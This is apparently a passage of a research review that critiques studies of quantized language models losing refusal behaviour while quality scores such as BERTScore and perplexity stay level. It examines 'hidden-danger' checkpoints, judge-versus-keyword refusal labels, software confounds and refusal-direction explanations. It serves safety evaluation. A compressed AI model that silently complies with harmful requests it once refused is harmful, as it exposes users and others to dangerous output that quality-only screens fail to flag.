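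Even here, BERTScore is better at detecting a loss of safety than at measuring its size. The AWQ version lost slightly more quality than the GPTQ version (13.67 points against 12.98) but only about half as many refusals. The correlation of +0.935 also depends heavily on the gap between the three broken checkpoints and the five sound ones. Among the five sound ones alone it drops to +0.47, though five checkpoints are too few for that figure to mean much.

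Whether a screen detects the damage also depends on the metric. Banterhearts measured accuracy on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, for the same files. The uncompressed model scored 37.0%, the AWQ version 67.5% and the GPTQ version 70.0%, so a team that screened on ARC would have approved both compressed versions. Rounding a model's weights is unlikely to improve its knowledge of science. Banterhearts suggests that the damaged models' answers probably just fit the scoring format better, since its benchmark scores count raw answers without correcting for format. MMLU rose by 1.0 point with AWQ and fell by 7.7 points with GPTQ, so a screen on MMLU would have caught only the GPTQ version.

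Phi-2 shows a similar disagreement in the opposite direction. In its GPTQ version, BERTScore rose by 3.21 points and ARC accuracy rose from 8.0% to 71.0%, but coherence fell by 6.22 points. Screening for coherence would have caught this checkpoint, which someone watching only BERTScore or ARC accuracy would have missed.

### Pooling the models

Opposite patterns can cancel when checkpoints from several models are combined in one calculation. The correlation between BERTScore and refusals is −0.28 for the eight Llama 3.2 1B checkpoints, +0.94 for the eight Qwen2.5 1.5B checkpoints, and +0.12 for all 16 together. A reader who saw only the combined figure might conclude that BERTScore has little to do with refusals in either model, which is wrong for Qwen2.5 1.5B, or that there is a weak positive correlation in both models, which is wrong for both.

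Banterhearts' pooled correlation for 41 checkpoints is also +0.12, and it is just as sensitive to which checkpoints are included. Leaving out the Q2_K checkpoints lowers it to −0.20. Leaving out Llama 3.2 1B raises it to +0.49 (p = 0.004), so a study of the other five models could have reported a significant link between quality and safety. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the checkpoints, is +0.02 for the same five models, so the apparent link comes from a few extreme checkpoints.

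Kadadekar calls this a direct instance of Simpson's paradox. The term usually describes a trend that holds within every group but disappears or reverses in the combined data. For example, a treatment can work better for both mild and severe cases but look worse overall because doctors gave it mostly to the severe ones. The six models don't share a trend that pooling could reverse, so "differences between groups" would be a more accurate name. The warning against setting a screen from a pooled correlation is still valid.

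### How much the sign splits prove

Kadadekar's broader claim is that every one of 36 pairings of a quality metric with a safety metric has a positive correlation in at least one model and a negative one in at least one other. This sounds like overwhelming evidence that the relationship varies, but chance alone would produce almost the same result. Suppose quality and safety were entirely unrelated, so that each model's correlation was equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability that six models would not all agree is

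$$1 - 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \frac{31}{32} \approx 97\%$$

About 35 of the 36 pairings would then split. If the pairings were independent, all 36 would split about a third of the time. A split would be surprising only if we had good reason to expect a strong relationship in every model.

The 36 pairings are also not independent. The number matches three quality metrics times six safety measures (refusal, truthfulness and bias, each labelled by keyword or fixed rule and by judge), counted once for raw scores and once for changes from the baseline. Within one model, subtracting the baseline shifts every point by the same amount without changing the correlation, so the two versions are nearly duplicates. All of the pairings also reuse the same checkpoints. Kadadekar acknowledges that the individual coefficients have little statistical power and rightly gives more weight to the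 list of hidden-danger checkpoints, treating it as the decisive evidence.

The paper and the project's report also disagree on the signs. For BERTScore and refusal, Kadadekar counts three models with a positive correlation and three with a negative one, while Banterhearts' table has two positive and four negative. The likely reason is that the table leaves out the AWQ and GPTQ versions of the two 7B models. Banterhearts' averages and ratios imply that BERTScore fell by about 9 points in the AWQ version of Qwen2.5 7B and by about 7 in the GPTQ version. Including those two versions changes that model's correlation from −0.61 to roughly +0.57, which would produce Kadadekar's count. The sign is therefore a poor basis for any claim about a model, since adding two checkpoints can reverse it.

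ROUGE-L gives a more consistent result, but one that counts against screening. Banterhearts also computed correlations after subtracting each model's average, so that they reflect only differences between versions of the same model. The correlation between BERTScore and refusal was +0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. For ROUGE-L and refusal, it was −0.35 with keyword labels and −0.63 with judge labels, both statistically significant. Versions whose text overlapped more with the reference answers tended to refuse less. Most of this pattern probably comes from the AWQ and GPTQ versions of the two Llama models and Phi-2, where ROUGE-L rose by between 12.55 and 27.29 points. The calculation also assumes the same slope for all six models, an assumption the rest of the data does little to support.

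### The screen applied to all 45 checkpoints

The most direct test skips correlations and applies the rule. If a team had approved every checkpoint whose BERTScore fell by no more than 2 points, these would have been the results (again a count from the published figures, with the BERTScores of the two Qwen2.5 7B checkpoints inferred as above):

| Format | Passed | Passed, refusal down by more than 10 points | Rejected | Rejected, refusal down by more than 10 points |
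|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | 28 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| AWQ and GPTQ | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 35 | 9 | 10 | 7 |

Of the ten checkpoints that the BERTScore screen rejects, seven lost more than 10 points on refusal, compared with nine of the 35 that it passes. A team that uses the screen to discard bad files would also discard some unsafe ones. But skipping safety tests for checkpoints that pass would be justified only if almost none of them were unsafe, and here 26% are. More than half of the 16 checkpoints with large losses would have been released without safety tests.

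The screen's error rate varied widely by compression method. Of the 28 GGUF files that passed, two (7%) should have failed, both at Q3_K_S or below. Someone who developed the screen on GGUF files could have excluded both by raising the minimum to Q4_K_M. That screen would still have approved seven AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints of the same six models, all of which had lost more than 10 points on refusal.

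## Whether the reported failures are real or produced by the measurement

Nine checkpoints in Kadadekar's audit kept their BERTScore while losing more than 10 points on refusal. That count depends on keyword labels and on the assumption that compression caused every difference between a checkpoint and its baseline. If the keyword list missed refusals, or if the software changed how the models answered, some of the nine may not be failures of the screen.

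### Refusals that keyword matching misses

Mistral 7B's refusal rate at Q8_0 is 23.6% by keyword detection and 91.3% by the judge model. Banterhearts traces the low keyword rate to Mistral's wording. The model often opens refusals with phrases such as "I must clarify that I", which match none of the roughly 15 patterns the keyword detector looks for. The two methods differ by more than 20 percentage points on 23 of the 51 checkpoints.

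A constant gap between the two methods would cancel out when a checkpoint is compared with its baseline, but compression can change the gap by changing how a model phrases its refusals. The uncompressed Llama 3.2 1B usually begins with "I can't assist with", while the GPTQ version's most common opening is "I can't fulfill that". A detector that catches the first phrase more reliably than the second will count some reworded refusals as lost. For Llama 3.2 1B, the gap grew from 6.4 points in the original to 30.3 in the GPTQ version. About 24 points of the 68-point fall therefore come from the choice of label, leaving 44 points.

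The refusal losses that Kadadekar publishes match the keyword figures. Banterhearts' judge figures for eight of the ten listed checkpoints (the nine hidden-danger ones and the near case) look different:

| Checkpoint | Change by keyword | Change by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | −68.18 | −44.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | −61.82 | −37.44 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | −55.45 | −28.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −22.73 | −22.73 |
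| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | −20.91 | −21.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | −13.64 | −3.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | −12.27 | −3.64 |
| Mistral 7B, Q2_K (near case) | −11.36 | −8.43 |

The last three lose less than 10 points by the judge's count, so they would drop off the list. All three are GGUF files.

The table leaves out Mistral's AWQ and GPTQ versions because Banterhearts gives only the largest change the judge measured across models in each format, 56.82 points for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ. No model under 7 billion parameters reaches either figure, so both must belong to a 7B model, and Banterhearts names Mistral as one source. If both are Mistral's, the keyword list understated the damage, since its rate for Mistral started at 23.6% and couldn't fall by more than 23.6 points.

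On these judge figures, none of the 34 compressed GGUF checkpoints lost as much as 10 points, and the largest loss was 8.89. The evidence against using BERTScore as a safety screen therefore now comes almost entirely from AWQ and GPTQ. The GGUF results don't show that the screen works for GGUF, because they include no large losses to test it on.

The judge can also be wrong, most plausibly on badly damaged models. By its labels, Llama 3.2 1B at Q2_K refused 97.7% of requests, compared with 36.8% by keyword, while BERTScore had fallen by 9.61 points. Banterhearts suggests that garbled text may account for part of a similar gap in Qwen2.5 1.5B at Q2_K. A refusal label on unusable text doesn't show that the model still recognises a harmful request. Agreement between keyword and judge on AdvBench was lowest at Q2_K, at 63%.

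Switching to judge labels also changes the correlations between quality and refusal. For Llama 3.2 1B, recomputing them from the published figures gives:

| Llama 3.2 1B checkpoints | Keyword labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Six GGUF | +0.92 | +0.29 |
| All eight | −0.28 | −0.77 |

The near-perfect correlation among the GGUF files disappears because the judge labels show almost no loss at Q2_K. With AWQ and GPTQ included, the negative correlation becomes much stronger. The correlation for Qwen2.5 1.5B is still strongly positive on judge labels, at +0.84 compared with +0.94. The contrast between these two models therefore doesn't depend on the keyword list, but it still depends on the AWQ and GPTQ runs.

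### What the second judge checked

Kadadekar addresses doubts about the labels mainly by using a second judge. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, relabelled 11,470 responses, and its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them. According to Kadadekar, none of the ten listed checkpoints changed category.

The agreement figure overstates how often the judges agreed on refusals, because it includes the bias questions, where they agreed 98.0% of the time. They agreed on 91.1% of AdvBench responses and 86.1% of jailbreak responses. On the audit's mix of these two prompt types, they disagreed on about 12% of responses, so their refusal rates could differ by as much as 12 points. A difference that size would not explain the largest falls in refusal rate, but it could put a checkpoint with a 12-point loss below the 10-point threshold.

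The claim that no checkpoint changed category is also hard to reconcile with the first judge's figures. In Kadadekar's summary by format, the largest change at Q3_K_S on that judge's labels is 8.18 points in either direction. Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S therefore fails the 10-point rule on those labels, yet it stays on the list. Kadadekar probably assigned the categories from keyword labels, in which case replacing one judge with another could not change them.

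Banterhearts reports "refusal deltas" of between −0.9 and −14.1 points for the nine hidden-danger checkpoints under the second judge, but it is unclear what these figures measure. If they are losses from baseline, at least one is far below the threshold, and none is close to the 44-point loss that the first judge found for Llama 3.2 1B. They may instead be differences between the two judges on the same checkpoint. That would fit the observation that the second judge, Claude, is stricter and counts as compliance some responses that the first judge called partial refusals. But a stricter judge might also find fewer refusals in the baseline, so these differences wouldn't show whether the losses grew or shrank.

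(The GGUF judge figures may have changed since April, too. At Q2_K, Kadadekar's largest judge change is 16.36 points, against 9.09 in Banterhearts' report. If the larger figure belongs to Mistral or Qwen2.5 7B and is a fall, one of the three doubtful checkpoints would meet the rule after all.)

The comparison of whole formats is much more persuasive. Claude found that the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints refused 34.4 points less than the baselines, and the first judge found a difference of 34.5 points. This agreement also helps with a problem in the Llama figures. Banterhearts switched its judge from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemma 3 12B, and the label counts in its files imply that Qwen labelled the Llama baselines while Gemma labelled the Llama AWQ and GPTQ versions. Part of the 44-point fall could therefore come from the change of judge. For Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma labelled both the baselines and the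 quantized versions, and still found falls of 16 to 30 points.

Both judges are language models, and they may share blind spots. Kadadekar recommends that people check the responses on which the judges disagreed. But many labels would have to be wrong to account for the largest losses. For the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the fall measured by the judge would shrink to below 10 points only if the judge had mistaken about 75 refusals for compliance among the 220 responses.

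### Ollama and Transformers

The software, unlike the labels, might explain why AWQ and GPTQ did so much worse than GGUF. Banterhearts ran the GGUF files, including all six baselines, in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ files in Transformers. Kadadekar doesn't list this difference as a limitation.

The runs nominally used the same settings, with greedy decoding and, in the safety tests, at most 256 new tokens. The prompts were also the same, but the software can present them to the model differently. A chat model learns to refuse in conversations where special markers show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Ollama normally adds these markers itself, whereas a script that uses Transformers has to add them. Without them, the model may treat a harmful request as text to continue. Banterhearts lists each model's own chat format for all of its runs,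 so any missing markers would be an error in the script.

Several results suggest that something other than rounding changed. ROUGE-L rose by 25.77 points for the AWQ version of Llama 3.2 1B and by 27.29 for the GPTQ version. Rounding a model's weights shouldn't make its answers that much closer to the references, but a change in the answers' length or format could raise the score that much. For example, if an output contains all ten words of a reference in order, shortening it from 40 words to 20 while keeping those ten raises ROUGE-L from 0.40 to 0.67, a gain of 27 points.

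Banterhearts instead attributes the higher quality scores to the models writing longer and more fluent text once they comply with harmful requests. That can't be right, because the quality prompts contain no harmful requests.

The changes in BERTScore also follow the software more closely than the compression method:

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ | Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.27 | +8.49 | +1.88 |
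| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.83 | 0.00 | −0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.46 | −0.26 | +0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −13.67 | −12.98 | −2.62 |

AWQ and GPTQ choose their rounded weights in different ways, yet the changes they produce differ by no more than 1.2 points on any model, while the changes vary by more than 20 points between models. A shared cause would produce this pattern, and one candidate is the software that both formats use. They also share a bit width and calibration text, so similar rounding damage remains possible. However, it would be strange for rounding damage to improve one model's text by 8 points and worsen another's by 13.

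This matters for quality as well as refusals. If switching to Transformers alone raised the BERTScore of Llama 3.2 1B by 12 points, for example, compression would have lowered it by about 3.5 points, and the checkpoint would have failed a comparison run within one program.

### The missing control run

To separate the two effects, somebody has to run the uncompressed model in Transformers. Let $S(w, e)$ be the refusal rate of weights $w$ in software $e$, with T for Transformers and O for Ollama. The reported change for a GPTQ checkpoint is then

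$$S(\text{GPTQ}, T) - S(\text{16-bit}, O) = \underbrace{S(\text{GPTQ}, T) - S(\text{16-bit}, T)}_{\text{compression}} + \underbrace{S(\text{16-bit}, T) - S(\text{16-bit}, O)}_{\text{software}}$$

The audit measured only the combined effect of compression and the difference in software. If the uncompressed Llama 3.2 1B refused nearly everything in Transformers too, compression would account for almost all of the loss. If it refused only about half, the audit's most striking result would be due mainly to software.

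Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) comes closest to such a control. Its experiment ran all six uncompressed models in Transformers, alongside the AWQ and GPTQ versions, on 100 harmful prompts. But it recorded only the models' internal signals and next-token probabilities. The models generated no responses, so the experiment gives no refusal rate.

The entropy of the first token, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, gives another reason to check the prompts. It averaged 2.47 nats for the uncompressed Llama 3.2 1B, which is as uncertain as a choice among about 12 equally likely tokens. The other five uncompressed models averaged between 1.81 and 2.65 nats. Yet in Ollama, Llama 3.2 1B opened more than half of its AdvBench refusals with the same words. A model that gave one opening token a probability of 95% would have an entropy below 0.8 nats, however it spread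 the remaining 5%.

A model can choose the same opening every time without being confident in it, so the figure doesn't prove an error. Still, one would expect spread-out probabilities if the script had supplied the prompts as plain text, without the chat markers. Even if that happened in this experiment, it might not have happened in the refusal tests. In those tests, the GPTQ version of Phi-2 most often began with "answer 1 research and identify" (after Banterhearts removed capitals and punctuation). This also looks more like a continued document than a reply to a user, though badly damaged weights could produce it too.

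At the audit's average speed, generating the missing control's 220 responses from one uncompressed model would take about ten minutes of GPU time. Kadadekar reports that the audit's 48,603 safety responses took about 35 hours.

### Sample size, prompts and access to the data

Chance is a poor explanation for the AWQ and GPTQ losses. All six models refused less in every AWQ or GPTQ version that Banterhearts tested. If each model had been equally likely to move up or down, all six would have moved in the same direction about 3% of the time. This calculation treats the six models, rather than the 11 checkpoints, as independent cases. It doesn't rule out the software problem, since a fault in the script could affect all six models.

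The audit provides much weaker evidence about the relationship between quality and refusal. The correlation of +0.15 between BERTScore and refusal across versions of the same model has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to +0.46, so the data are compatible with a moderate positive relationship. Banterhearts estimates that the study had only a 14% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the one it found. Kadadekar claims only that teams still need to test safety when quality is good, not that quality and safety are unrelated.

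Each result also comes from a single compressed file. Some trust scores in Hong and colleagues' tests depended on the calibration sample, so a second GPTQ file of the same model, calibrated on a different sample, might fall on the other side of the threshold. A model that had lost 40 points would very probably still fail.

The quality and safety scores come from different prompts. This is a strength when testing a quality screen, because a team that uses such a screen would measure quality on ordinary tasks and never see the responses to harmful requests. It would be a weakness only if the aim were to explain individual responses.

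Objections about scope are harder to answer. The largest model has 7.6 billion parameters, all prompts are in English, and each test is a single exchange. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 billion parameters or more. The much smaller losses that von Rad and colleagues found with AWQ and GPTQ are a reason for caution even at 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Kadadekar's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and Banterhearts states that its reports have had no outside peer review. The work shows signs of needing review. For instance, *Technical Report 146* labels the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 7B as hidden dangers, but the paper doesn't. Such inconsistencies can't create a 40-point loss, but they make access to the raw responses more important. Kadadekar offers reviewers the scores and analysis scripts but withholds the harmful responses, which is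 a reasonable precaution. An outsider who wants to relabel the responses therefore has to generate them again.

### What survives the objections

The two GGUF hidden-danger checkpoints are the most doubtful of the nine, because their losses shrink to 3.64 points each when measured with Banterhearts' judge labels. The AWQ and GPTQ losses are real in the sense that those files, run in that way, refused far fewer harmful requests, and two judges agree on this. The audit doesn't establish how much of the loss compression caused.

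The cause of the failures matters less to a team about to release a model than to a researcher. Users receive the weights and the software together, and a model that stops refusing because of a formatting error is just as unsafe as one with damaged weights. If the team compared its new setup with the old one using BERTScore alone, it would approve the Llama 3.2 1B checkpoints whatever the cause. This argument holds only if the team's script behaves like the audit's, because users would never encounter a fault that exists only in the test script.

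Banterhearts ran both the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B in Transformers, so a change of software can't explain the difference between them. The AWQ version lost only about half as many refusals as the GPTQ version, at almost the same BERTScore. Their refusal rates differ by 23 points by keyword and by 13 points when Gemma judges both. Either gap is too large to attribute to chance, even though this is the widest keyword gap among the five models that have both formats. A quality screen would have rejected both files, so this is not a failure that the screen would have missed. Still, the comparison shows that versions of nearly equal quality can have clearly different refusal rates in the same software.

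## Why quality can stay level while refusal falls

When a checkpoint keeps its quality score but stops refusing, both facts need explaining. The steady score is fairly simple to explain. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the loss of refusals, but none fits all the evidence.

### Ordinary text in the tests and in the tuning

Perplexity on Wikipedia is an average over text that contains no harmful requests, so a model could lose every refusal without its score changing. Adding some refusals to the test text would help only a little. If 1% of the tokens open a refusal, and compression cuts the model's probability for those tokens from 0.9 to 0.1, the average log-probability falls by 0.01 × ln 9 = 0.022, so perplexity rises by only 2.2%. When Lin and colleagues compressed Llama 2 7B with AWQ, its perplexity rose by slightly more than that, and they reasonably counted this a success.

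In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues trace the lost refusals to how people tune post-training quantization (PTQ). They usually tune it to match the original model's outputs closely on sample text, which gives no extra weight to the outputs that matter for safety. A chat model is a pretrained model that has been trained further, partly to teach it to refuse. If rounding erases some of that further training, the model moves back towards its pretrained version, which writes fluently but refuses much less.

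Perplexity could even improve as a result. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 6.14 on Wikipedia text, while the chat version has 7.23. The pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B also have lower perplexity than their chat versions.

Wee and colleagues stored both the weights and the internal signals in 4 bits, which does more damage than rounding the weights alone. They measured safety as accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

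| Version | Perplexity | General accuracy | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 16-bit | 6.14 | 67.24 | 50.3 |
| Chat, 16-bit | 7.23 | 68.03 | 62.6 |
| Chat, DuQuant | 9.22 | 62.31 | 51.6 |
| Chat, QuaRot | 8.81 | 63.02 | 54.8 |
| Chat, SpinQuant | 8.57 | 64.57 | 54.9 |
| Chat, OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.32 | 57.5 |
| Chat, their own method | 8.41 | 65.54 | 60.1 |

Among the four existing methods, lower perplexity always goes with a higher safety score, even though the paper concludes that perplexity and safety are decoupled. The same is true of the methods tested on Qwen2, and very nearly true on Llama 2. Anyone choosing among those methods by perplexity would have chosen the safest one.

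Their own method is the exception, and it gives better evidence for their explanation. It builds on OSTQuant but tunes the compressed model $Q$ with a different target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_Q) - 0.75 \, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{pretrained}} \,\|\, p_Q)$$

The first term pulls the compressed model towards the chat model, using the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely. The second pushes it away from the pretrained model, using the 500 tokens on which the chat and pretrained models differ most. On Llama 3.1, the safety score was 2.6 points higher than with OSTQuant, while perplexity was slightly worse. Both methods used the same 128 Wikipedia passages, so the gain came from the target and not from added safety examples.

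However, the gain was only 0.8 points on Llama 2 and 0.3 on Qwen2, and SafetyBench doesn't measure refusals. A model can pick the right answer to a safety question and still comply with a harmful request.

Tuning also can't be the whole cause, because models lose refusals under forms of compression that involve no tuning at all.

### Lost refusals with a compressed cache

One such form is simple rounding of the key-value cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Bruce Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed only the keys and values of 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights at 16 bits. The software computed a separate scale for each token as the model ran, so it needed no sample text.

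The study used 1,894 prompts. Of these, 520 came from AdvBench and 320 from HarmBench, both sets of harmful requests. Another 450 came from XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look dangerous. The rest were 541 instructions with checkable formatting rules and 63 prompts that the researchers wrote or chose. The main runs used the same software for the original and compressed versions, which removes the biggest doubt about the audit's AWQ and GPTQ results. A classifier called WildGuard labelled the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 188 of 200.

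Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance. This measure ignores prompts that the compressed model newly refuses, so the table also gives the overall refusal rate. All refusal figures are for AdvBench:

| Model | Cache | Perplexity | Refusals turned into compliance | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4-bit | 5.22 to 5.37 | 15.2% | 63.1% to 61.9% |
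| Yi-1.5 9B | 3-bit | 5.30 to 6.66 | 20.1% | 91.9% to 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3-bit | 6.43 to 30.96 | 1.7% | 93.1% to 96.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3-bit | 5.54 to 27.41 | 43.7% | 96.9% to 55.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3-bit | 7.73 to 11.72 | 0.8% | 99.0% to 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2-bit | 7.73 to 2,589 | 91.8% | 99.0% to 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4-bit | 6.52 to 44,985 | 90.3% | 99.0% to 10.0% |

Perplexity can give both false reassurance and false alarms about refusal. Mistral's perplexity rose by 3%, which most teams would accept, yet the model complied with 15.2% of the requests it had refused before. Llama 3.1's perplexity rose by a factor of 4.8, but the model lost only 2% of its refusals. Phi-3.5-mini lost 44% of its refusals with almost the same rise in perplexity, a factor of 4.9. Qwen deteriorated sharply on both measures.

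(The paper's text says that Qwen's perplexity at 6 bits is 1,803 times the original. Its table gives a perplexity of 1,803.20, compared with 6.52 at 16 bits and 6.90 at 8. The increase is therefore about 277-fold, and the text apparently uses the perplexity itself as the ratio. The model is broken either way.)

The Mistral result is the paper's main example of a silent failure, but it is weaker than it looks. The original model refused 328 of the 520 harmful requests. After compression it complied with 50 of those 328, but it also refused about 44 that the original had answered, so its refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points. The 50 new compliances should still worry anyone who relies on the original model's safety tests.

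The results are quite different under the test used for hidden-danger checkpoints, a fall of at least 10 points in the refusal rate. Of the 44 compressed runs on AdvBench (11 models at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits), 16 lost that much, and in all 16 perplexity had risen by at least 26%. A screen that allowed perplexity to rise by up to 0.5 would have rejected all 16, along with ten runs whose refusal rate had not fallen that far. None of the 18 runs that passed lost more than 3.5 points.

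That is a much better record than BERTScore had in Kadadekar's audit, where nine of the 35 checkpoints that passed had lost more than 10 points. But 18 runs is a small sample, and even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

The screen's false alarms can still reflect real problems. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1 refused 30.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 7.6%. On HarmBench, it complied with 12.0% of the requests it had refused before. These changes would have given a team good reason to reject the model, even though its overall refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 65.3% to 76.6%.

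Some of Qwen's labels are hard to interpret. WildGuard classified the 4-bit version's responses as refusals for 97.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts but only 10.0% of AdvBench's harmful requests. A model that had only lost the ability to tell harmful from harmless requests would refuse both at similar rates. The 4-bit version's perplexity was almost 45,000, so much of its output could be gibberish that the classifier labels unpredictably. However, in a small sample, human annotators who counted gibberish as refusal found about the same share of lost refusals as WildGuard did.

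Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou got a more worrying result when they ran the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, in vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve models. They tested two standard 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. The refusal rate on 100 AdvBench prompts fell from 99% to 93% with one format and to 69% with the other. They don't report perplexity for this test, so it's unclear whether a quality screen would have caught the drop to 69%.

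The damage appeared even with short prompts, which put little into the cache. Adding 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before the request did not consistently worsen the losses in Qwen or Mistral.

### Weak signals and rounding noise

The researchers' explanation is geometric. At each layer, a model represents a token as a vector of several thousand numbers. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the space of these vectors. Removing the part of the vector along that direction made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

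Perplexity depends on all $d$ dimensions of the vector, while refusal depends on a small subspace $S$. Let $h$ be the vector and $\Pi_S h$ the part of it that lies in $S$. The energy of a vector is its squared length, and $\alpha$ compares the energy per dimension in the refusal subspace with the average over the whole vector:

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert \Pi_S h \rVert^2 / |S|}{\lVert h \rVert^2 / d}$$

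If rounding adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every dimension, the ratios of signal to noise for the whole vector and for the refusal subspace are

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{full}} = \frac{\lVert h \rVert^2}{d\,\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}_S = \frac{\lVert \Pi_S h \rVert^2}{|S|\,\sigma^2} = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{SNR}_{\text{full}}$$

The noise is equally large in every dimension, so it distorts weak signals most. Suppose a vector has 1,000 dimensions with an average energy of 1 in each, and refusal depends on one dimension with an energy of only 0.01, so $\alpha$ is 0.01. If rounding adds noise with a variance of 0.01 to each dimension, the whole vector's signal has 100 times the energy of the noise, and perplexity should hardly change. In the refusal dimension, however, the signal and the typical noise both have a size of 0.1. If the model refuses whenever the value in that dimension is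 positive, the noise reverses about 16% of its refusals.

Removing one more bit roughly doubles the size of the noise. The noise then still has only 4% of the whole vector's energy, but it reverses about 31% of the refusals.

A few dimensions with unusually large values can make this worse if all dimensions share one scale. At 4 bits, a range of 15 gives steps of 1, so a dimension that varies by only 0.4 will often round to a single value and lose the information it carried. With its own scale, that dimension would have steps of about 0.03.

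Results from using separate scales support this part of the explanation. For Gemma 2 9B at 2 bits, giving each group of 64 dimensions its own scale cut the share of lost refusals from 92.0% to 2.7%. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 7B at 4 bits, but keeping the first two of its 28 layers at 16 bits cut the share from 90.3% to 1.9%. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou based a diagnostic test on such differences between models. These repairs show where the damage arises, but they probably restore text quality too, so they don't show that refusals are more fragile than everything else the model does.

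The central claim about $\alpha$ has less support. According to the paper's abstract, the refusal subspace is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the full space. But the derivation is conditional, showing that an $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain the results if refusal directions carry far less energy than average. The most direct evidence is a comparison of two models, in which the rounding error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times larger in the model that benefited less from separate scales.

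The value of $\alpha$ also can't be very small for all 11 models. Llama 3.1 kept refusing even though its perplexity nearly quintupled, so its refusal signal must be either fairly strong or far from the point where the model's decision changes. Qwen's perplexity got much worse as its refusals collapsed, which can be explained without any special weakness in the refusal subspace.

Random noise by itself also doesn't make a model refuse less, because it can turn compliance into refusal too. In Mistral, the changes were roughly balanced, with 50 in one direction and 44 in the other. But Qwen and Gemma refused 99% of AdvBench prompts before compression, so nearly every change in those models had to be a lost refusal.

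### Models that keep the refusal direction but stop refusing

Banterhearts looked for similar damage in the AWQ and GPTQ versions of the audit's six models. For each version, the project took the average internal vector over 100 harmful prompts and subtracted the average over 100 harmless ones:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Compression barely moved the usual estimate of the refusal direction, so it did not destroy that direction. In all 11 compressed versions, the estimate had a cosine similarity of between 0.980 and 0.999 with the uncompressed model's, and its length changed by at most 2.3%. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.980, and its refusal rate, measured by keyword, fell 68 points. The AWQ version of Mistral 7B had a cosine of 0.999, and its rate still fell 16 points.

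These cosines make random noise an unlikely cause of the audit's losses, at least at the layer that Banterhearts examined. If each prompt's vector has independent errors of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the angle $\theta$ between the old and new directions, each averaged over $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless prompts, is roughly

$$\tan^2\theta \approx \frac{2\,\sigma^2 d}{n \lVert r \rVert^2}$$

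For Llama 3.2 1B, $d$ is 2,048 and $n$ is 100. A cosine of 0.98 then implies $\sigma$ is about 3% of the length of $r$. Noise that small compared with the gap between harmful and harmless prompts should rarely reverse a decision.

A systematic error is still possible, because subtracting one average from the other hides any shift that harmful and harmless prompts share. Suppose harmful prompts average 10 along the refusal direction, harmless ones average 0, and the model refuses above 6. If compression lowers both averages by 5, they become 5 and −5. Their difference is still 10 and points the same way, so the cosine is 1, but the model no longer refuses the typical harmful prompt. To check for this, Banterhearts would have to report where the harmful prompts lie along the original direction, not just how far they lie from the harmless ones.

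The other probes were also inconclusive. Banterhearts predicted that compressed models would be less certain about the first token of their reply to a harmful prompt. AWQ raised this uncertainty, measured as entropy, in four of five models, but GPTQ lowered it in five of six. In Llama 3.2 1B, entropy rose by 0.073 nats with AWQ and fell by 0.394 nats with GPTQ, although refusal fell by more than 60 points in both versions. A separate probe of confidence in the first token added little, because the changes in confidence and entropy had a correlation of −0.99.

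For the last probe, Banterhearts selected the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. On average, compression caused 1.40 times as much error in these "safety neurons" as in the others, and the ratio was above 1 in all 11 versions. This might reflect how the project chose them, since neurons whose activity differs a lot between prompts may also have larger values in general, and so larger absolute errors.

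Banterhearts concludes that none of the probes can tell safe versions from dangerous ones. The experiment couldn't have tested that, because it included no compressed version that had kept its refusals. Its group averages for the neuron ratios match a comparison of seven hidden-danger checkpoints with the four Qwen versions, whose failures were visible because their BERTScore fell along with their refusals.

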